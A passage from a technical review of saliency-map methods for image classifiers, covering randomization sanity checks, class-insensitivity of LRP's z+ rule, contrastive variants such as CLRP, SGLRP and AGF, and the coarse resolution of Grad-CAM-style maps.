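In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed another way to check whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Their test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compares each new map with the original. The comparison usually uses structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. Randomizing the upper layers changes the network's predictions, so a map that explains those predictions should change too.

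Sixt and colleagues also ran this test. Even after they randomized some of the convolutional layers, SSIM stayed close to 1 for the methods that had converged. With the z+ rule, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map but left its pattern intact. This fits the rank-1 explanation, in which the upper layers can change only the number that multiplies the pattern.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by this test. Guided Backpropagation does worse on it than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the drop in the network's output much better than those from the other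 three methods.

One reason for the conflict is that noisy maps score well when compared using SSIM. SSIM depends on how far two maps vary together, and two maps of pure noise do not vary together at all, so a method that drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so at least part of their good result is not evidence that they explain the network.

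The other reason is that a partly randomized network keeps much of its old behaviour. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a correct map will leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. In ResNets, skip connections also carry activations past a randomized layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with the original ones.

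Large activations also tend to keep their influence under random weights. Binder and colleagues derived the probability that a group of small activations overtakes a group of large ones in a randomly weighted sum. If the groups are the same size and every large activation is at least ten times as large as every small one, the probability is at most about 3%.

The result of the randomization test can also depend on whether scores are signed. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients failed the test with absolute scores but passed it with signed ones. They accept that a map should depend on the network's weights, but recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to compare methods that pass.

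This criticism is a weak defence of the z+ rule. The cosine similarity test keeps all the trained weights and randomizes only the relevance, so behaviour that survives in a randomized network cannot explain its results. Shared blank areas make maps for two classes somewhat alike, but they don't explain why a cat and a dog in the same picture get equal scores for both classes. The blurring test is inconclusive here because ImageNet photographs usually show only one main object.

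### Alignment with the input image

Zheng and colleagues attribute the maps' stability under random weights to the resemblance between filtered maps and the input image. They call this resemblance "alignment" and measure it as the cosine similarity between the map and the image.

A second theorem extends the idea to several layers. It assumes that the weight vectors of a hidden layer's units are orthogonal and equally long. If the relevance reaching this layer is proportional to its activations, the filtered map below aligns with the layer's input at least as well as it would if the relevance were random. Alignment in the upper layers therefore helps alignment further down. Random weights nearly meet both conditions, so this effect persists when the upper layers are randomized, and the map stays much the same. The weights of a trained VGG-16 meet the conditions less well, which partly explains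 why its maps resemble the photograph less.

The theory covers Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence for these methods but could not derive it from their theorem on non-negative matrices, because the methods' matrices still contain negative weights.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their theory against the rank-1 explanation, which they took to imply that no change to the upper layers can affect the map. Instead of randomizing weights in VGG-16, they deleted most of them, keeping only 0.25% of the input units in the linear layers and only the first row and column of each filter in the convolutional layers. The maps lost far more of their content than they had under random weights. Zheng and colleagues concluded that maps survive randomization because it preserves alignment, which deletion destroys.

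The experiment shows that some changes to the upper layers alter the map, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem excludes matrices with zero or orthogonal columns, and deleting nearly all the weights is likely to create both. Convergence in convolutional layers is also partly local. If the remaining weights in the linear layers send relevance to only a few positions, the rest of the map goes dark even though each position has converged.

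In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues questioned whether large activations matter as much as Binder and colleagues suggest. They propagated relevance from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% that were above zero. The two maps differed when propagation started from a low layer, but not when it started from a high one. This result counts against an explanation based on large activations alone. It also fits the rank-1 explanation, which predicts that any two starting patterns will lead to the same map if they pass through enough layers.

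The two theories are compatible. The rank-1 theorem explains why the maps approach a single pattern, and the alignment theory describes what that pattern looks like.

### Different rules at different depths

By 2019, many researchers had stopped using a single LRP rule for the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the common alternative, composite LRP. It uses the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In the lowest layer or layers, it often uses the flat rule, which spreads a unit's relevance evenly over all its inputs.

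The combination is meant to avoid the weaknesses of both rules. The basic rule keeps negative contributions in the layers that decide between classes, but its maps become noisy if it is applied through many layers. The alpha-beta rule produces smoother maps, but they stop distinguishing between classes if the rule is applied too close to the output. On a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that maps from any single rule hardly changed with the class, while maps from the combination did.

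They also measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell inside the box around the labelled object. Pascal VOC photographs can contain objects of several classes, and each class got its own map. The ImageNet photographs have one labelled class each.

| Positive relevance inside the box | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP (z+ rule in the convolutional layers) | 53.9% | 69.0% |
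| Basic rule throughout | 48.0% | 63.2% |
| z+ rule throughout | 40.3% | 69.9% |
| Same score for every pixel | 32.2% | 54.7% |

The first and third rows use the same rule in the convolutional layers and differ only in the fully connected ones. Changing the rule there helped a lot on Pascal VOC, where a map has to pick out the right object, but barely changed the ImageNet average. On ImageNet, it helped for objects that filled no more than a quarter of the picture (34.7% against 30.6%). The comparison between datasets is imperfect because the two networks also differ in depth.

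The measure makes sense only if the networks rely on the labelled objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with average colours. The logit for the class fell more when they covered the object.

Sixt and colleagues tested composite LRP and argue that it does not remove the underlying problem. On VGG-16, relevance does not converge in the fully connected layers, but it starts to converge at the first layer that uses the alpha-beta rule. Changing the class can therefore make whole regions brighter or darker, but the fine detail inside each region stays the same. If a cat and its collar lie in one bright region, the map cannot show that "cat" depends on the fur and another class on the collar.

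On ResNet-50, composite LRP still converged across the whole image. This network has only one fully connected layer, and the layer before it averages over all positions, so every position in the last feature maps starts with the same gradient. Those maps are only 7 by 7 cells, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix most of the grid.

Another remedy is to subtract what the classes have in common. CLRP does this, and so do Zhang and colleagues, who subtract a map for all classes together from the map for one class.

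### Which LRP is class-agnostic?

When Gur and colleagues call LRP class-agnostic, they mean LRP with the z+ rule throughout. The label fits that version well but is less accurate for others. Using the z+ rule throughout was also a normal choice at the time. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) mentions the z+ rule in every hidden layer as a default strategy in computer vision, alongside composite LRP.

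| Version of LRP | Does relevance converge? | Does "class-agnostic" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule throughout | Yes, very quickly | Yes |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 throughout | Yes | Largely |
| Composite, on VGG-16 | Only in the convolutional layers | For fine detail, but not for regions |
| Composite, on ResNet-50 | Yes | Largely |
| Basic rule throughout | No | Not for the scores, though the maps can look alike |

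The basic rule is the least clear case. Its scores depend on the class, and on Pascal VOC it placed more relevance on the correct object than the z+ rule did. Yet its maps for the tiger cat and the Bernese mountain dog looked much the same to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, with a dense scatter of positive and negative points over the same areas. Masks and switches may explain why the points cover the same areas, since they limit which units can receive relevance for either class. The points differ in sign and strength between the classes, but this is hard to see by eye.

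## How do CLRP, SGLRP and AGF make a map specific to one class?

CLRP and SGLRP build on LRP with the z+ rule, whose maps hardly change with the class. They subtract what the target class has in common with other classes. AGF also contrasts the target class with the others at the start, but it then uses gradients at every layer.

### Subtracting a map for the other classes

Gu and colleagues noticed that LRP assigns high relevance to pixels on strong edges whichever class it explains. The pixels that distinguish the target class get more relevance in its map than in the maps for other classes, though they may not be the brightest pixels in its map. Comparing two maps should therefore reveal them.

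CLRP first computes an ordinary map $R$ by propagating the target's logit. It then computes a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for an opposing concept such as "not a zebra". It subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative values to zero:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The opposing concept has two versions. CLRP1 spreads the target's logit evenly over the output units of all the other classes and propagates it from there. If the target has a logit of 20 and there are 999 other classes, each starts with about 0.02. CLRP2 starts from the target's own output unit, with the same logit, but reverses the sign of the weights leading into that unit. Hidden units that lowered the target's logit now count as positive contributors and receive the relevance.

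Both versions of CLRP give the same result for the toy network at (1, 1), where the z+ map for A is (2, 1). CLRP1 moves A's logit of 3 to B, the only other class, and gets (1, 2). CLRP2 changes A's weights from 2 and −1 to −2 and 1, so the second hidden unit receives all 3 and the map is again (1, 2). Subtracting this from A's map leaves (1, −1), and the positive part is (1, 0).

The z+ rule conserves relevance, so the two maps have the same total. Gu and colleagues note that the maps therefore do not need to be rescaled before subtraction, a step that a single noisy pixel could distort. Equal totals also mean that the differences add up to zero, so some pixels are positive unless the two maps are identical. CLRP therefore produces a map even for a class that is not in the picture. On photographs with several objects, Gu and colleagues found that the maps always differed between classes but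 did not always make sense.

CLRP2 also works for hidden units, which have no obvious set of rivals. Gu and colleagues used LRP and CLRP2 to explain eight active units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, for a photograph the network classified as a toyshop. LRP gave almost the same map for all eight. CLRP2 highlighted a toy lion for one unit, a gorilla for another and a monkey for a third, although two of its maps highlighted the same tiger.

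### One backward pass instead of two

Under the z+ rule, the share of relevance that a unit passes to each input depends on the weights and activations, but not on how much relevance the unit has. Once the network has processed a photograph, all the shares are fixed, so the map for any starting vector $v$ is $Zv$, where $Z$ is the product of the layers' matrices of shares. The rule is therefore linear in the initial relevance:

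$$Z v_{\text{target}} - Z v_{\text{rest}} = Z\,(v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{rest}})$$

So CLRP1 needs only one backward pass, starting from a vector with positive and negative entries, which is (3, −3) in the toy network. A passes its 3 to the first hidden unit and B passes its −3 to the second, because those units made the only positive contributions to the two logits. The first hidden unit gives the pixels (2, 1) and the second gives them (−1, −2), which add up to (1, −1), as before. Only the last step, removing negative values, is not linear, so it must come after the relevance has reached the pixels.

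CLRP2 changes the weights of the last layer, so its two passes can be merged only from the last hidden layer down. Like the z+ rule, the other LRP rules are linear because the proportions in which they divide a unit's relevance don't depend on how much relevance it has.

### Stronger penalties for likely rivals

In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida wrote CLRP in this one-pass form and then replaced the starting vector. SGLRP starts from the gradient of the target's softmax probability $p_t$ with respect to each logit:

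$$R_n = \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial S_n} = \begin{cases} p_t\,(1 - p_t) & \text{if } n = t \\ -p_t\, p_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a network gives its three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is the target, the starting vector is (0.24, −0.18, −0.06). The values add up to zero, as in CLRP, but the more likely non-target class gets three times the penalty of the other, while CLRP would penalise both equally.

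This matters most when there are many classes. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, and the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6, "elephant" 0.39, and 998 other classes 0.01 in total. CLRP assigns about 0.1% of the penalty to "elephant", while SGLRP assigns 97.5% to it. The table shows how this difference could change a map with three regions. The first three rows are invented for illustration, and each map starts with a total relevance of 1.

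| | Zebra region | Elephant region | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP for "zebra" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| LRP for "elephant" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| LRP, average of the other classes | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CLRP for "zebra" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| SGLRP for "zebra" | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

When an image contains an elephant that is not the target class, CLRP subtracts an average map, which removes the background but leaves some of the elephant. SGLRP subtracts a map almost identical to the elephant's, so the elephant no longer appears in the result.

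Iwana and colleagues saw this effect with VGG-16. SGLRP removed almost all of the spider from the map for "spider web", and it removed the guitars and a chair from the map for "banjo". It also did better than CLRP on a photograph of water ouzels, which they attribute to ImageNet having roughly 60 bird classes. Equal penalties can even move relevance to the wrong place. In their example, two rival classes cancel all the relevance of the hidden unit that contributes most to the target, so the map highlights a different pixel.

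SGLRP did poorly when the target filled the whole picture. It also failed when the target was a minor part of the scene, as with "chocolate sauce" in one photograph, because the other classes overwhelmed it. CLRP had the same problem. On InceptionV3, LRP, CLRP and SGLRP all produced very sparse maps, possibly because of the network's complex structure.

### Different formulas under the name CLRP

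Gur and colleagues write CLRP differently from its inventors. Their formula starts the map for the other classes from those classes' actual logits, then rescales it to the same total as the target's map. Sixt and colleagues also start from the actual logits and make the totals equal. The table compares the starting vectors for logits of 4, 3.31 and 2.21 (probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), with each vector divided by the target's value.

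| Starting vector | Target | First rival | Second rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CLRP1, original formula | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| CLRP, formula of Gur and colleagues | 1 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| SGLRP | 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The changed formula can add a rival's map instead of subtracting it, because logits can be negative. If the two rivals had logits of 4 and −3, their total would be 1, and rescaling it to the target's 4 would turn them into 16 and −12. Subtracting the second rival's map would then add it with three times the weight of the target's own map. Gur and colleagues also keep negative values in the finished map, whereas the original CLRP sets them to zero. Their results for CLRP therefore may not apply to the original method.

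### How much is left after the subtraction?

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not stop relevance from converging under the z+ rule. Using VGG-16 and a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, they computed an LRP map for each animal and scaled both maps to between 0 and 1. The difference between the maps had an L1 norm of only 0.000371. This is probably an average per pixel rather than the usual sum of absolute values, because the colour scale for the difference extends to −0.005. They report that CLRP's results look similar to this difference.

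If the convergence were complete, two maps with the same total would be identical and CLRP would return zero everywhere. A CLRP map therefore shows only what has not converged, which software brightens for display. In the earlier example of repeated toy layers, subtraction after three layers leaves a positive part of (0.037, 0), which appears as (1, 0) after rescaling. After ten layers almost nothing would be left, but the picture would be the same. Iwana and colleagues likewise divide each map by its largest value, so their pictures do not show how small the difference was.

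A small remainder can still be informative. In photographs of zebra and elephant herds, CLRP and SGLRP highlighted the zebras for the class "zebra", which would be unlikely if the remainder were only rounding error. This is compatible with the theory, because convergence in convolutional layers is partly local.

The fine detail is less trustworthy, because where relevance has converged locally, the difference between two maps still contains the pattern they share. That pattern emphasises edges, which probably explains the edge bias that Gur and colleagues criticise in CLRP and SGLRP. A user can reasonably rely on such a map to tell the zebra from the elephant, but not to identify which stripes influenced the classification.

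The separation may also depend on the network. Contrastive Excitation Backprop is a related method that reverses the last layer's weights much as CLRP2 does. Sixt and colleagues expect its maps to become class-insensitive again if the network has more fully connected layers, because the method applies the contrast only at the last layer.

### How AGF builds its map

AGF first changes the logits so that the target always wins, provided its own logit is positive. It replaces each logit $S_k$ with

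$$\tilde{S}_k = S_t \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_k - S_t}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest difference between the target's logit and any other. The target keeps its logit, and every other class gets a lower value that depends on how far its logit was from the target's. Suppose the logits are 10 for dog, 6 for cat and 0 for car, and the target is cat. The ordinary softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.02. The new logits are 4.8, 6 and 3.6, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.72. Gur and colleagues want to stop the predicted class from dominating the explanation.

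If the target's logit is negative, the formula has the opposite effect. Multiplying a negative number by a factor below 1 moves it towards zero, so every other class ends up above the target.

The method then computes the initial relevance by differentiating the target's new probability with respect to the last hidden layer and multiplying the result by that layer's activations. Like SGLRP's starting vector, this relevance contrasts the target with the other classes, because the softmax gradient is negative for each of them.

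From there, AGF runs two calculations side by side. One is ordinary backpropagation of the new probability, which provides a gradient at every layer. The other propagates relevance in two ways:

$$C_i = \sum_j \frac{|a_i w_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'} |a_{i'} w_{i'j}|} R_j, \qquad A_i = \sum_j \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i'j}|} R_j$$

$C$ splits relevance among a unit's inputs in proportion to the size of each contribution (input times weight), ignoring sign, while $A$ uses only the size of the weights. For example, if a unit has inputs of 1 and 4 with weights of 2 and −1, its relevance is split 1:2 in $C$ and 2:1 in $A$. Maps from $A$ are blurrier and less sensitive to edges, which helps in the early layers, where feature maps mostly contain edges and texture.

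#### Splitting the picture into foreground and background

AGF uses $C$ to roughly divide the picture, treating positions with positive relevance as foreground and the rest as background. Each position's activations across all channels form a list of features. AGF rescales these values, averages the lists separately over the foreground and the background, and then finds the mixture of the two averages that best matches each position.

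Suppose two channels average (0.7, 0.5) in the foreground and (0.5, 0.7) in the background. A position with values (0.66, 0.54) is a mixture of 0.8 foreground and 0.2 background, so it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The method sets negative scores to zero. It scores the gradients the same way, which produces two maps, $F_a$ from the activations and $F_\nabla$ from the gradients.

This step suits AGF's aim of showing which pixels belong to a class. In the earlier boxer example, the flank can get a high score if its features resemble those of the face more than those of the lawn, but this score is not evidence that the network used the flank.

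#### Adding the parts and restoring the total

One more map, $M$, multiplies activations by gradients, averages the products over the channels and keeps the positive part. AGF combines everything except $C$ into a residual:

$$r = A + F_\nabla + \frac{F_a + M}{1 + \exp(-C)}$$

The fraction reduces the influence of $F_a$ and $M$ where $C$ is low, because its denominator is 2 where $C$ is zero and approaches 1 where $C$ is large. $F_a$ and $M$ both depend on the activations, which Gur and colleagues blame for highlighting the wrong objects.

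Adding $r$ to $C$ makes the total relevance too high. As in RAP, the method subtracts an equal amount from every position where $C$ is not zero:

$$R = C + r - \frac{\sum r}{\Gamma}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the number of such positions. This restores conservation, and negative scores again mark the background. AGF then repeats the procedure in the next layer down. In the fully connected layers it uses a simpler version whose only residual is $M$, in the layer next to the convolutions.

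CLRP and SGLRP add class information only at the start, while AGF uses $F_\nabla$ and $M$ to add it in every convolutional layer, which should help prevent convergence. Both $C$ and $A$ divide relevance into non-negative shares, so on their own they would probably lose the class information, as the z+ rule does.

### What the ablation measured

Gur and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated their pixel-deletion test, in which a higher score is better.

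| Version of AGF | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 38.9 |
| $C$ alone, with no residual | 38.2 |
| Without $A$ | 34.6 |
| Without $F_a$ | 37.5 |
| Without $F_\nabla$ | 37.1 |
| Without $M$ | 37.2 |
| Without the weighting of $F_a$ and $M$ by $C$ | 37.5 |
| Grad-CAM map in place of the residual | 37.1 |

$C$ alone scores within 0.7 points of the complete method, so the residual as a whole adds little. Removing a single part of the residual lowers the score more than removing all of it, which suggests that the parts mainly correct each other. $A$ seems especially important for this balance. RAP, which uses no gradients below the output, scored 38.7.

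The complete method's score is for explaining the predicted class. The ablation therefore does not measure how well each version separates classes, although gradients are included mainly for that purpose. A better ablation would use photographs with two objects and compare the versions' explanations of each object.

### Explaining the probability instead of the logit

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) extend contrast to gradient methods. They first show why a map for a single logit can mislead. Adding the same amount to every class's weight on a pixel in a linear classifier changes all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. The pixel's score for each class changes, but the difference between any two classes' scores does not.

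Their method, weighted contrast, subtracts the other classes' maps in proportion to their probabilities. For gradients, this gives the same map as differentiating the softmax probability, apart from a constant factor:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1 - p_t)\left(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \ne t} \alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

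In the toy network at (1, 1), the contrast is (3, 0) − (0, 3) = (3, −3), which is four times the probability's gradient given earlier. One backward pass is enough for any number of classes.

The weights $\alpha_s$ are the same as SGLRP's penalties. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they are 0.75 and 0.25. Wang and Wang still consider SGLRP "insufficiently justified" because it uses the softmax gradient only as initial relevance. But they also prove that, for linear propagation rules, the layer at which the method forms the contrast doesn't matter, which weakens their criticism.

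One example shows what the method adds to Grad-CAM. A network misclassified a photograph of a black-footed albatross, giving "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.73 and the correct species 0.22. Wang and Wang blurred the pixels with negative scores in the albatross map, which should leave the evidence for "albatross" intact. The probability of "albatross" fell to 0.01 when they used the ordinary Grad-CAM map, but rose to 0.84 when they used the weighted version. Most of the bird was evidence for both species, and only the contrast between classes identified the parts that favoured the albatross.

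Wang and Wang also compared their weights with two simpler choices. Subtracting only the strongest rival makes the maps for the top two classes exact negatives of each other and leaves out the third class. Subtracting the average of all rivals, as CLRP does, left Grad-CAM's maps almost unchanged on a dataset of 200 bird species, because positive and negative scores from the 199 rivals largely cancelled out. This second result does not apply to CLRP itself, because maps under the z+ rule have no negative scores to cancel, and the average of the rivals' maps has the same total as the target's map.

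Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) largely confirmed the results in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, although their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. They remark that the method's success is unsurprising, because the experiments measure it by changes in the same probability that the method explains. They also found that when one class dominates, the weighted map looks much like the ordinary one. The other classes then have similar, tiny probabilities, and their maps tend to cancel. The original blurring experiments used only photographs in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1.

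Contrast also requires signed maps, so Wang and Wang removed Grad-CAM's final ReLU. Eriksson and colleagues removed the absolute values from FullGrad, but the resulting maps were entirely negative, so they had to rescale the maps to see any contrast.

### Choosing the rivals

Gu and colleagues admitted that CLRP draws similar maps for similar classes. Much of the later work focuses on this case and differs mainly in how it chooses the classes to compare. An early example, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), adapts Grad-CAM to answer "Why P, rather than Q?", where the user names both classes. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same question.

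For each target class, *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) takes as rivals the three classes that the network most often confuses with it on a separate set of photographs. It averages the rivals' gradients and removes the component of the target's gradient that lies along this average. If the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the average is (1, 1), CASE removes (2, 2) and keeps (1, −1). Making the average ten times as large would not change this result, but it would greatly change the result of plain subtraction. The map could vanish if the two gradients pointed in the same direction, but this happened in none of 4,774 maps.

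CASE uses the same rival classes for every photograph of a class, so an elephant next to a zebra would affect the map only if the network often confused the two animals. SGLRP would penalise the elephant because its probability is high in that photograph. CASE is therefore better suited to telling a tiger shark from a great white shark than to separating unrelated objects. Its greater specificity can also lead it to highlight pixels that matter less to the network's score. On VGG-19, covering the brightest pixels in CASE's maps reduced the network's confidence less than doing the same with two related methods, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM. Williamson and colleagues explain that features unique to one class may influence the score less than features the class shares with others.

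*Finer-CAM* (2025) lets the user adjust how strongly to suppress features that similar classes share. Weak suppression shows the outline of the object, while strong suppression shows only the details that distinguish it from those classes. CLRP and SGLRP fix this strength in their formulas. A full contrast between two bird species should leave out most of the bird, so it is unsuitable for outlining the object.

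Instead of comparing classes, *DiffCAM* (2025) shows how an image differs from a chosen group of other images, which may even belong to the same class. Gur and colleagues had used a similar idea to explain networks trained without labels, by subtracting the internal features of the most similar other image. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) still compares two classes but replaces pixels with visual concepts that it extracts automatically. It divides the difference between the two logits among these concepts and also reports each concept's effect on each logit. This distinguishes a concept that raises both logits equally from one that affects neither, although both contribute zero to the difference.

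## What does it mean for a map to reach the input image?

Grad-CAM is the only method without a tick in the input-domain row, because its map has the same grid as the layer it is computed from. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last stage of ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the map to the image size by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells into smooth blobs without adding information.

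A coarse map is good enough for some tasks. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with the labelled object. On VGG-16, the error rate for the top class was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain pixel gradients.

### What enlargement assumes

Enlarging the map assumes that the information in each cell comes from the patch of image directly beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", but considers it roughly justified because convolutional networks preserve location.

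A network's filters and pooling layers determine how much of the image each cell in a convolutional layer can depend on. Each 3 by 3 filter covers one cell beyond its own position on every side, and each pooling layer doubles the reach, in input pixels, of the filters after it. In VGG-16, a cell in the last convolutional layer can depend on a square of 196 by 196 pixels, while the enlarged map shows its score mainly on 16 by 16. Pixels near the middle of the square usually have the most influence, so placing the score there is often roughly right, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

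### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They removed the last pooling layer from a VGG-16 and cut the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of cells to the fully connected layers. The remaining five rows still draw on pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels (24% of the image) have no influence on the output. The network ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

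They then made two sets of 100 images, each showing two animals of the same class with one of them in the unseen strip. They made one set by joining parts of two photographs and the other with an image generator. The score is the map's L2 norm (the square root of its summed squares) inside the strip, divided by its L2 norm over the whole image. A correct map would score 0%, and a map with the same value everywhere would score about 49%.

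| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

All these methods combine feature maps, and all except HiResCAM give each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map has the values (3, 3) in two cells, and the class score is twice the first cell and ignores the second. The gradient is (2, 0). Grad-CAM uses its average, 1, as the weight and returns (3, 3), which highlights the second cell even though it doesn't affect the score. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and returns (6, 0).

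Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of this for a small network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, which ignores the lower half of the image. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the ignored half.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) found the same fault with a different experiment. They arranged four photographs in a square but passed each one through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier. The top left and bottom right photographs showed the same class. Grad-CAM's map for the top left classifier highlighted both, although the bottom right photograph could not affect that classifier's output. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input avoided this almost perfectly,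 because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Rao and colleagues point out that the test cannot show whether the scores inside the correct photograph are right.

LRP also did well on this test, but that doesn't guarantee that the pixels it marks as relevant affect the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), an extended journal version, shows that one can rewrite a network without changing its outputs so that LRP's z+ rule gives high relevance to pixels with no influence.

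Both experiments rely on artificially cut connections, and the fault matters less in some ordinary networks. In a ResNet, all cells of a feature map in the last convolutional layer have the same gradient. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that averaging these gradients changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical at that layer. The fault can affect networks like VGG, whose fully connected layers treat positions differently.

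### HiResCAM and LayerCAM

Despite its name, HiResCAM ("High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping") produces the same grid as Grad-CAM at a given layer, but it scores each cell more accurately. If the layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's scores add up to the logit, apart from the bias. Draelos and Carin conclude that HiResCAM is then guaranteed to highlight only locations the network used.

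This guarantee holds for cells, not for pixels. In the network with the unseen strip, HiResCAM correctly gives zero to the bottom nine rows of cells, but the enlarged map is then blank over the bottom 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image has no influence on the prediction. Pixels in the rest of the blank area, 37% of the image, can change the prediction, but HiResCAM can never highlight them.

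Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on 1,449 photographs from Pascal VOC, using a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 that they had modified so that the maps would differ. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used was always zero, which follows from their defining those locations by the HiResCAM scores. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines (31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet). Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes.

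Draelos and Carin do not count this in Grad-CAM's favour, because a network may rely on things outside the object, such as the tracks under a train. In chest scans, Grad-CAM could mislead a doctor. For two lung abnormalities, it highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs.

LayerCAM tries to get a finer grid by reading shallower layers. Like HiResCAM, it gives each cell its own weight, but it first sets negative gradients to zero:

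$$\mathrm{HiResCAM}^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{LayerCAM}^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right) A^k_{ij}\right)$$

For class A in the toy network, HiResCAM gives (6, −3) and LayerCAM gives (6, 0). The difference matters more when a location has evidence both for and against the class. If one feature map contributes 6 there and another contributes −5, HiResCAM scores the location 1 and LayerCAM scores it 6. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues merge maps from several depths, so that deep layers locate the object roughly and shallow layers add detail.

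Maps taken from shallower layers are usually less accurate. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) tested PCS, a method designed for intermediate layers, on a modified ResNet. The localization score of PCS was 30.97% lower at the first stage, which has 56 by 56 cells, than at the last, which has 28 by 28. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes the lower accuracy to noisy gradients in the intermediate layers and weights the feature maps using LRP instead.

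### Different routes to the pixels

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients differentiate with respect to the pixels, and LRP passes relevance back to them, so all three compute a separate score for every pixel. Gur and colleagues also mark FullGrad as reaching the input image, but it computes only part of its map at pixel resolution.

VGG-16's convolutional layers have 4,224 channels, and FullGrad adds one grid of bias terms for each. Only the 128 grids from the first two layers are as large as the image. Another 1,536 have 14 by 14 cells, like a Grad-CAM map. Because of FullGrad's rescaling, enlarged grids probably make up most of the final map. The pixel term and the first two layers add sharp edges. If Grad-CAM gets no tick because its scores come from a coarse layer, FullGrad should arguably get only half a tick.

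Even a method that scores each pixel separately may not explain the class at that level of detail, as the convergence under the z+ rule showed.

#### Fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM

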